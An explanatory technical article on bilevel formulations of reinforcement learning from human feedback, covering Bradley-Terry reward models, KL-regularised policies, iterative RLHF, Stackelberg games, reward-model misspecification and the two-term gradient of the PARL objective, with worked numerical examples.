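# Bilevel formulations of reinforcement learning from human feedback that model data collection

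## What is RLHF, and what is a bilevel optimisation problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's comparisons of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula to score it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip or a chatbot give helpful answers. People look at two outputs and pick the better one. A reward model, trained on many such choices, gives each output a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the method as an important tool for deploying current machine-learning systems.

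The reward model learns from outputs that the system produced, and the system produces different outputs once it has trained on the reward model. Bilevel formulations of RLHF include this mutual dependence in the optimisation problem, so that fitting the reward model accounts for how the system will change when trained on it.

### Policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning treats the system in training as a policy: a rule $\pi$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. For a simulated robot the state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and the action a set of torques. A policy running from some starting state traces out a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that follow. Each step earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and the return of the trajectory is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between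 0 and 1:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. That expectation runs over trajectories, and their probabilities depend on the policy. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product:

$$\rho(\tau;\pi)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{h}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

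where $\rho(s_0)$ is the chance of the starting state and $P$ describes how the environment moves from one state to the next. A new policy therefore means a new distribution of trajectories, even in an unchanged environment.

Language models fit the same description. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines the policy as a function that takes a prompt and the text generated so far, and gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). But people judge whole responses, so the reward applies to the complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a trajectory is a prompt with its response.

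### From comparisons to a reward model

A person who compares two outputs supplies a choice and no number. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden reward, and that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

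$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With equal rewards the probability is one half. With a reward gap of 2 it is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$, so about one person in eight would still pick the item with the lower reward. With a gap of 4 the probability is about 0.98.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

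$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)}\Big[\mu\log\sigma(r_\phi(\tau_1)-r_\phi(\tau_2))+(1-\mu)\log\sigma(r_\phi(\tau_2)-r_\phi(\tau_1))\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred the first item and 0 if they preferred the second. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set it to one half for a tie. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 2 in favour of the first item. If the person agrees, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss; if the person disagrees, it adds 2.13. Now suppose 100 people compare the same two items and 88 choose the first. The loss is then lowest at a gap of $\ln(88/12)$, which is almost exactly 2. The size of a reward difference is thus an estimate of how consistently people choose one way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on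 reward differences.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. For a language model, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also describes people only roughly. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in reward grows, but a tired labeller can press the wrong button even on an easy case. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and caps predictions at 0.95. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the model as a local approximation, in which the reward stands for whatever the labellers responded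 to in the outputs they happened to see. On that reading, a reward model isn't guaranteed to be accurate for outputs unlike those in its data.

### From a reward model to a policy

Once there is a reward model, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues the policy maximised predicted reward plus an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping its actions random enough to explore. Developers of language models usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective as

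$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

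This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is optimal, we solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which for each prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_r$. A constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels against $Z(x)$, so the ambiguity that comparisons leave in the reward does not affect the policy.

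In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 10% of the time, and the reward model scores A higher than B by 2. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.1\,e^{2}\approx0.74$ for A and 0.9 for B, so the new policy gives A 45% of the time. It gives A 86% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and 14% with $\beta=5$. A real language model has too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$ with a practical amount of compute, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the solution instead of calculating it directly.

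In this example, the reward model affects which pairs a labeller sees when comparing samples from the new policy, and this is the dependence that the bilevel formulations model. Two responses drawn independently are both A 1% of the time under the reference policy, but 20% of the time under the new policy at $\beta=1$.

### The loop, and whether it runs more than once

Christiano and colleagues joined the two stages into a loop. Training starts from a randomly initialised policy. People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the program fits a reward model to these first labels. The policy then trains to maximise the predicted reward. As its behaviour changes, the program picks pairs of clips from the new trajectories for people to compare, and refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Policy training, labelling and refitting run at the same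 time.

The program also selected which of the policy's pairs to send to people. It trained three reward models on resampled versions of the data, started with ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and sent the pairs for which the three models' predictions differed most.

The method required a modest amount of human time. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and 700 labels brought the policy close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. Training with 5,500 human labels gave substantial learning on most of the seven games but did not always match training on the true score. For a backflip, which had no ready-made reward, 900 comparisons in under an hour were enough. Many of the other runs replaced the human with a simulated teacher, a program that checks which clip earned more true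 reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues restate the loop as a cycle of three steps: find the optimal policy for the current reward model, collect comparisons of that policy's trajectories, and refit the reward model to them. This idealises the original loop, in which the policy did not have to reach its optimum before the reward changed, and the database kept comparisons from every earlier policy as well as the current one.

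Many language-model developers collect human comparisons in a single round. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model first learns from examples of good answers. Labellers then compare pairs of its responses, and those comparisons form a static dataset. Developers fit a reward model to this dataset and use it to train the policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this offline RLHF, and uses the term online RLHF for settings where developers can keep collecting comparisons during training.

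Iterative RLHF is the practical form of the second kind. In each round described in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), the developer updates the policy on all the data collected so far, samples a large batch of prompts, draws two responses to each from the current policies and asks for a preference. The batches are large because updating a language model is expensive. Comparisons of outputs from the policy being trained are called on-policy data, although Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term loosely for data from the current family of models, not just the latest version.

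*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how Anthropic and Meta collected new comparisons from crowdworkers roughly every week, using updated versions of their models. Meta also began Llama 2's training with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout, so even this iterative system trained its reward model on both old and new data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's own account, reports that crowdworkers clearly preferred models from the repeated procedure to models trained on the static dataset.

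Each round of iterative RLHF refits the reward model to fresh data, but the fitting procedure still does not account for where the data came from. It treats the comparisons as given, and the next round of policy training treats the reward model as given. Whether alternating in this way differs from solving the joint problem is a general question in optimisation, which economists encountered long before anyone trained a language model.

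### Bilevel problems

An optimisation problem is bilevel when one of its constraints requires some of the variables to solve another optimisation problem. In symbols,

$$\min_{x}\;f(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\min_{y'}\;g(x,y').$$

The choice of $x$ is the upper level and the choice of $y$ is the lower level. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) also uses the game-theoretic names. The upper-level player is the leader, who chooses first and anticipates the reply, and the lower-level player is the follower, who sees the leader's choice and responds optimally. The names go back to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets with one dominant firm. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) credits Bracken and McGill with introducing the general mathematical form in 1973.

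Stackelberg's market is small enough to solve by hand, and *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) works through it in general form. In the numerical example here, two firms make the same product in quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and each unit sells for $12-q_1-q_2$ above its cost. Firm 1 earns $(12-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$, and firm 2 earns $(12-q_1-q_2)\,q_2$.

Suppose first that each firm treats the other's output as fixed. Setting the derivative of firm 2's profit to zero gives its best response, $q_2=(12-q_1)/2$, and by symmetry firm 1's is $q_1=(12-q_2)/2$. Both equations hold only when each firm makes 4 units. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

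Now let firm 1 lead. It knows that firm 2 will answer with $(12-q_1)/2$, so it puts that expression into its own profit before optimising:

$$\Big(12-q_1-\frac{12-q_1}{2}\Big)q_1=6q_1-\frac{q_1^2}{2}.$$

The derivative is $6-q_1$, so firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 responds by making 3. The margin drops to 3, but firm 1 now earns 18 and firm 2 only 9. The only change is that firm 1 no longer treats $q_2$ as a constant; costs, demand and the way firm 2 responds are the same as before.

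The derivatives show where the difference comes from. When each firm produces 4 units and $q_2$ is held fixed, the slope of firm 1's profit is $12-2q_1-q_2=0$, so firm 1 has no reason to change its output. But if firm 1 produces an extra unit, firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit. Each unit that firm 2 cuts is worth 4 to firm 1, so this reaction adds 2 to the slope. Optimisation researchers call the full derivative, which includes the follower's reaction, the hypergradient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies the extra term as exactly what separates a leader from a player who moves at the same time as its opponent.

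Alternating between the firms does not recover the leader's solution. If they start at outputs of 6 and 3 and firm 1 treats the 3 as fixed, it cuts its output to 4.5. Firm 2 then raises its output to 3.75, firm 1 cuts again to 4.125, and the outputs converge to 4 and 4. Repeated best responses can therefore converge to a point the leader would not have chosen. Compared with outputs of 4 and 4, the leader's solution raises the leader's own profit but lowers the firms' combined profit from 32 to 27, so a bilevel solution is worth having only if the upper-level objective is the right one.

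A bilevel problem can also be ambiguous when the follower has several equally good responses, because the leader's result depends on which one the follower picks. In an example from Salas, the leader minimises $|x|+y$ and the follower minimises $-xy$ with $y$ between 0 and 1. At $x=0$ the follower is indifferent. If it picks $y=0$, the best choice for the leader, then $x=0$ is optimal. If it picks $y=1$, the problem has no exact solution, because the leader's cost approaches zero as $x$ approaches 0 from below but jumps to 1 at $x=0$. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the optimal policy is unique. With a KL penalty, it is unique whenever the policy can represent any distribution over responses, since the closed form above gives a single policy for each reward.

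In one bilevel formulation of RLHF, the leader chooses the reward model's parameters, and the follower is the policy trained on that reward model. The leader's loss uses comparisons of the policy's outputs.

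## Why does it matter which policy produced the preference data?

The policy that generates the outputs determines which pairs a preference dataset compares, but this choice of policy often makes no difference to the resulting reward model. The best fit is the same for any policy that samples every relevant pair, provided that comparisons are unlimited and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards the reward model can represent. The policy matters when the reward model is misspecified (no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences), when there are few comparisons, or when the policy never produces some of the outputs.

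### When the source makes no difference

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss so that the frequency of each pair stands apart from people's preferences about it. For a single prompt, the average loss per comparison is

$$\text{constant}+\sum_{\{y,y'\}}q(y,y')\;\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\phi(y)-r_\phi(y'))\,\big].$$

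Here $q(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that pair $y$ with $y'$, and $p^*(y\succ y')$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The divergence is zero when the predicted probability equals the true one. The constant does not depend on the reward model as long as the data are fixed.

The policy that produced the data affects this sum only through the weights $q$. If some reward model makes every divergence zero, it is the best fit whatever the weights are. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the weights determine which pairs get the better fit. A pair with zero weight drops out of the loss, so wrong predictions about it carry no penalty.

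The policy need not sample every pair directly. If people compare A with B and B with C, the Bradley-Terry model implies the reward gap between A and C. When each response has its own free score, the comparisons only need to link all the responses in one connected network. If the network splits into two parts, the data don't determine how rewards in one part compare with rewards in the other.

### A reward model that can only score length

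A small example shows what happens when no reward model makes all the divergences zero. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 2 and 1 and lengths 0, 1 and 2. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the data are unlimited. But the reward model can only be $w$ times the length, so $w$ is the only parameter to fit.

| Pair compared | True reward gap | Length gap | Fitted $w$ |
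|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B is 2 higher | B is 1 longer | 2 |
| A and C | C is 1 higher | C is 2 longer | 0.5 |
| B and C | C is 1 lower | C is 1 longer | −1 |

For each pair alone, some value of $w$ fits perfectly, but the three values differ even in sign, so length counts as good in some pairs and bad in others. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest at $w\approx0.43$, which matches none of the three values. B is the best response, but no value of $w$ ranks it first, because a positive $w$ puts C first and a negative $w$ puts A first.

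Suppose developers now refit the reward model after each round of training, using only comparisons of the two responses that the latest policy favours. If the first round gives $w=2$, the learned rewards of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4, so the new policy favours C and B. People prefer B, the shorter of the two, and the refit gives $w=-1$. The learned rewards become 0, −1 and −2, so the policy now favours A and B. People prefer B again, but this time it is the longer of the two, so the refit gives $w=2$ and the cycle repeats. The policy's top choice alternates between C and A, although people choose B most of the time in every round.

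The alternation depends on the policy concentrating on its favourites. Suppose instead that the policy is the KL-penalised optimum from the previous section, with equal reference probabilities, and that people compare two independent samples from it. With $\beta=1$ the policy keeps sampling all three responses, and repeated refitting settles at $w\approx0.29$. With $\beta=0.2$ the loop goes back to alternating, between about 1.97 and −1.00. (Refitting to all comparisons collected so far would also damp the swings, since each new batch is a smaller part of the data.)

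Statisticians study such loops as performative prediction, where a model changes the data it is later evaluated on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to reward models. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on outputs of the policy optimised for it gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution changes only gradually with the reward parameters. The last condition generally fails in RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. In the length example with $\beta=0.2$, the value $w\approx0.13$ is performatively stable, but refitting from any other value near it moves $w$ further away.

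### How realistic is misspecification?

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of comparisons makes a policy worse. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the policy's parameters limit which rewards the method can represent. In the example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, training raises $\theta$ to match people's preference for the first. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one. The trained policy then has a lower average reward than the policy it started from, even with unlimited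 data and no labelling errors.

Larger models can reduce misspecification, but they can't always remove it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that modern models are expressive enough to make many problems approximately well specified. This applies to the length example, since a large network can score much more than length. But greater expressiveness doesn't help when the Bradley-Terry form itself is wrong. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that if different groups of people each follow a Bradley-Terry model with different rewards, the combined population generally follows no single Bradley-Terry model. No network that gives each response a single score can then fit the data exactly.

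Their numerical example shows how sensitive the result can be to the mix of responses in the data. Half of the users assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. With unlimited data, the fitted model ranks responses by how often each beats a response drawn from the data. When the third response makes up 2% of the data and the other two share the rest equally, the second response ranks highest. When the third makes up 4%, the first response overtakes it. Such a small change can reverse the order only because the population is almost evenly split on the top two, with 49.8% of choices between them going to the first response.

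Extra data cannot remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of simulated preferences, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one altered so that it did not. Going from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that the reward model cannot represent the true human reward exactly. The parameters that best fit the starting policy's outputs then generally differ from those that best fit a later policy's outputs, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, because the inputs change while the rule that labels them stays the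 same, and the model can only approximate that rule. In a toy experiment, the true reward was a bumpy function of two numbers, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The model ranked the first policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

### Few comparisons and missing outputs

Even when the reward model is well specified, the policy that produced the data affects how quickly the estimate improves. In the two-response example of the previous section, the reference policy gives A 10% of the time and the trained policy gives it 45% of the time. Suppose the true reward gap is 2 and people compare 1,000 pairs of independent samples from each policy. The reference policy yields about 180 pairs with one A and one B, and the trained policy about 495. The estimated gap has a standard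 error of about 0.23 with the reference policy's data and 0.14 with the trained policy's. Both estimates converge to 2 with more data.

Newer policies do not always give more useful data, though, because comparisons from a policy that has nearly finished learning provide little information about the alternatives. Once a policy gives A 99% of the time, only about 20 of the 1,000 pairs contain both responses, and the standard error rises to roughly 0.7.

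Ge and colleagues prove that if the model is well specified and their regularity conditions hold, ordinary maximum likelihood on the original data predicts as well on a new distribution as any method can, up to a constant factor. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ data points, with a multiplier that grows when the original data carry little information about the parameters that matter on the new distribution. Developers would therefore gain nothing in the long run by reweighting old comparisons to resemble the new policy's outputs if the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood is no longer optimal in this sense when the model is misspecified.

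The extreme case is a response that the policy never samples. If every response has its own score, the data doesn't determine the score of a missing one. A reward model with shared parameters will still extrapolate a score, but that score may be wrong. In the length example, comparing only A with B gives $w=2$ and predicts a reward of 4 for C, whose true reward is 1. A language model gives every possible response some positive probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion won't appear in any realistic dataset. In practice, then, a missing response is the same problem as too little data.

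Real datasets show similar differences. Pukdee and colleagues fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on general instruction-following data from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, reached 74% and 75%, and the model trained on SHP reached 78%. The datasets differ in their prompts and labels as well as in the policies behind the responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the policy.

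### Reward models and preference models

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use the dependence on the data policy as an argument against using reward models at all. They propose training a preference model instead, which takes two responses and directly predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then train the policy toward a Nash equilibrium of this model, where no other policy produces responses that people would prefer to its own more than half the time.

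A reward model gives each response a single score, which summarises how the response fares against all the others in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. If that policy changes, the averages change, and the scores may have to change too. An ideal preference model predicts the share of people who prefer the first response in a pair, and this prediction does not depend on how often the pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers running several rounds of training would have to relearn a reward model each time, but could keep a preference model and add to it.

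The paper notes that with approximate models or finite data, a preference model may depend on the data policy too, because its accuracy for a given pair depends on how much data there is nearby. The main text states that a reward model depends on its data distribution, but the theorem in the appendix proves this only for preferences that no Bradley-Terry model can capture.

Under that condition, the difference between preference models and reward models is partly a matter of how restricted each model is. In the length example, a preference model with a free entry for each pair would learn that B beats A 88% of the time and beats C 73% of the time, whatever the mix of pairs. A reward model with a free score for each response would do equally well. A preference model that could use only the difference in length would have the same problem as the length-based reward model. Preference models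 do have an advantage when people's choices do not fit any single scale, as in the mixed populations of Shirali and colleagues.

### How much the error can grow

None of these arguments puts a number on how badly a reward model can mislead a policy that has moved away from its data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive such a bound. They compare the score that developers measure for a trained policy with the score it would have under the true reward, and split the difference into three parts. Sampling error comes from measuring on a limited number of prompts and responses. Clipping error arises because developers cap extreme values when they estimate the KL penalty. The remaining part, reward-shift error, comes from using a learned reward on outputs unlike its training data, and it satisfies

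$$\text{reward-shift error}\;\le\;\mathcal{C}(\pi)\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},\qquad \mathcal{C}(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\Big)^{2}\right]}.$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on its training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, and $D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the new policy. The coefficient $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that were rare in training.

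In the two-response example, the training policy gives A 10% of the time. For a policy that gives A 45% of the time, $\mathcal{C}$ is $\sqrt{0.45^2/0.1+0.55^2/0.9}\approx1.54$, and for one that gives A 99% of the time it is about 3.1. So if the learned reward is typically off by 0.1 on the training data, its average error is at most about 0.15 under the first policy and 0.31 under the second. The coefficient grows quickly when a policy favors outputs that were rarer during data collection. If a policy always gives a response that had a probability of one in 10,000, $\mathcal{C}$ is 100 and the same 0.1 error gives a bound of 10, which is uninformative because Tang and colleagues take rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

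The bound is consistent with the conditions above. If the learned reward has no error on the training distribution, the right-hand side is zero however far the policy moves among outputs that distribution covers. Misspecification and scarce data both make $L_{\text{train}}$ positive, and moving the policy can then amplify the error. If the new policy produces outputs that the training distribution excludes, $\mathcal{C}$ is infinite. Fresh comparisons from outputs close to the current policy's can lower $\mathcal{C}$, and additional relevant data can lower $L_{\text{train}}$. But the bound is a worst-case limit, and developers generally can't compute it, because $L_{\text{train}}$ measures error against the true reward and they only have comparisons.

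### The complaint against iterative RLHF

Iterative RLHF refits the reward model to new comparisons but treats those comparisons as given. Chakraborty and colleagues object that this step "completely ignores" the data's dependence on the policy and gives an "incorrect objective" for the reward parameters. Ding and colleagues raise the same objection for language models and say this omission causes distribution shift and poorer alignment.

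Both papers state the complaint generally, but it holds only if the reward model is misspecified. If the reward model can represent the true preferences and comparisons are unlimited, each refit recovers the true reward from any policy's pairs, as long as that policy gives every response some probability. The next policy is then optimal for the true reward, so ignoring the dependence does no harm. Scarce data and missing outputs are real problems for iterative RLHF, but these papers describe a different flaw. Both write the loss as an expectation, which amounts to assuming unlimited comparisons, and a softmax policy such as a language model gives every response some probability. Under misspecification, the dependence does matter. In the length example, the reward model never settled, even though developers used fresh data from the latest policy in every round.

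## How does the bilevel formulation put data collection into the objective?

The bilevel formulation measures a reward model's loss on comparisons between outputs of the policy that would result from training on that reward model. Changing the reward parameters therefore affects the loss by changing both the model's predictions and the pairs that people compare. The gradient has one term for each effect, and iterative RLHF uses only the term for predictions. Other bilevel approaches to preference learning keep the comparison data fixed and connect the reward and the policy differently.

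### The PARL problem

PARL, short for policy alignment in reinforcement learning, began in 2023 as *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities*, by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues. That version used the economists' picture of a principal who sets incentives and an agent who responds to them, such as a government that sets tax rates and a household that then decides how much to work. The version at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024 applies the same structure to RLHF. The leader chooses the reward parameters $\phi$, and the follower is the policy, with parameters $\theta$:

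$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)\sim d_\phi}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

Here $R_\phi(\tau)$ is the learned return of a trajectory, and $\ell_\phi$ is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, applied to one comparison. (PARL maximises the log-likelihood of the labels, which amounts to the same thing.) The data distribution $d_\phi$ is where the formulation differs from ordinary reward modelling:

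$$d_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)=\rho\big(\tau_1;\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big)\;\rho\big(\tau_2;\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big)\;h(\mu\mid\tau_1,\tau_2).$$

The last factor is the probability that a person gives the label $\mu$ to this pair. To draw one comparison from $d_\phi$, a developer would train the policy to its optimum on $R_\phi$, run it twice independently, and show both trajectories to a person.

Compare this with round $t$ of iterative RLHF, where the developer has a reward model with parameters $\phi_t$ and minimises

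$$\mathcal{L}_t(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)\sim d_{\phi_t}}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)\big].$$

The old parameters $\phi_t$ determine the pairs, and the new parameters $\phi$ determine only the predictions. In PARL the same $\phi$ does both.

PARL's sampling distribution is an idealisation. For example, the program of Christiano and colleagues selected pairs by how much its reward models disagreed, and it also reused old comparisons. A selection rule like this would add another factor to $d_\phi$, which PARL leaves out. That factor would also change with $\phi$, because the rule uses the reward models' predictions.

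### The two terms of the gradient

To see how the loss responds to $\phi$, write $z$ for a whole data point $(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)$ and treat the expectation as a sum, $\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\sum_z d_\phi(z)\,\ell_\phi(z)$. Both factors depend on $\phi$, so the product rule gives two sums. Since $\nabla d=d\,\nabla\log d$, both are expectations over the same data:

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi(z)\big]}_{\text{fitting term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_\phi}\big[\ell_\phi(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log d_\phi(z)\big]}_{\text{data-dependence term}}.$$

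The fitting term is the usual gradient for a reward model. If $p_\phi$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_\phi}\big[(p_\phi-\mu)\,\nabla_\phi\big(R_\phi(\tau_1)-R_\phi(\tau_2)\big)\big].$$

When people choose $\tau_1$ more often than predicted, a step against this gradient widens the reward gap in its favour.

The data-dependence term needs the derivative of $\log d_\phi$, and most of that expression drops out. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of the label's log-probability and the log-probabilities of the two trajectories. The label depends on the person and the pair, so its derivative is zero. Each trajectory's log-probability is itself a sum over the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's actions, and only the actions depend on $\phi$. This leaves

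$$\nabla_\phi\log d_\phi(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{h}\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big(a^{i}_h\mid s^{i}_h\big),\qquad \nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}=\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\phi)}.$$

The matrix $d\theta^*/d\phi$ describes how the trained policy's parameters would shift if the reward parameters changed slightly. It is the counterpart of firm 2's reaction in Stackelberg's market, but it comes from a whole reinforcement learning run instead of a one-line formula, so estimating it takes a lot of computation.

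Descending the data-dependence term works like an ordinary policy gradient with the negative loss as the reward, so it shifts the policy away from pairs with above-average loss and towards pairs with below-average loss. Only a pair's loss relative to the average matters, because the expectation of $\nabla_\phi\log d_\phi$ is zero. A pair can have a high loss because the reward model predicts it badly or because people disagree about it. The term treats both cases alike, which affects whether the true reward minimises the objective.

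In iterative RLHF, the data come from the fixed distribution $d_{\phi_t}$, so the derivative of $\log d$ is zero and only the fitting term remains. If the rounds converge, the fitting term is zero at the final parameters. The data-dependence term can still be nonzero there, just as the follower's reaction was nonzero in Stackelberg's market.

In the length example from the previous section, repeated refitting with $\beta=1$ settled at $w\approx0.29$. At that value, the policy gives A 24% of the time, B 32% and C 43%, and the fitting term is zero.

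The full gradient at that point is about 0.043, so lowering $w$ would reduce the loss. Pairs of B and C account for most of this gradient. They have the highest average loss, 0.77, because the model predicts that people will choose the longer response, while most people choose B. Lowering $w$ makes the policy give C less often, so fewer comparisons pair it with B. When the leader's objective includes this effect, the best value is $w\approx0.22$, which reduces the loss only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.678. These figures include pairs in which both samples are the same response, where the label is a coin flip and the loss is 0.69.

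### Fixed data and moving data

Most research on stochastic bilevel optimisation studies problems of the form

$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D}\big[F(x,y^*(x);\xi)\big],$$

where the data distribution $D$ does not depend on $x$ or $y$. Tuning the settings of a learning algorithm is a typical case. The leader picks the strength of a regulariser, the follower trains a model with that regulariser, and the leader measures the trained model's error on a fixed validation set. The leader's choice changes the model but leaves the validation set as it was. The hypergradient still includes the follower's reaction, because the trained model $y^*(x)$ appears inside the loss.

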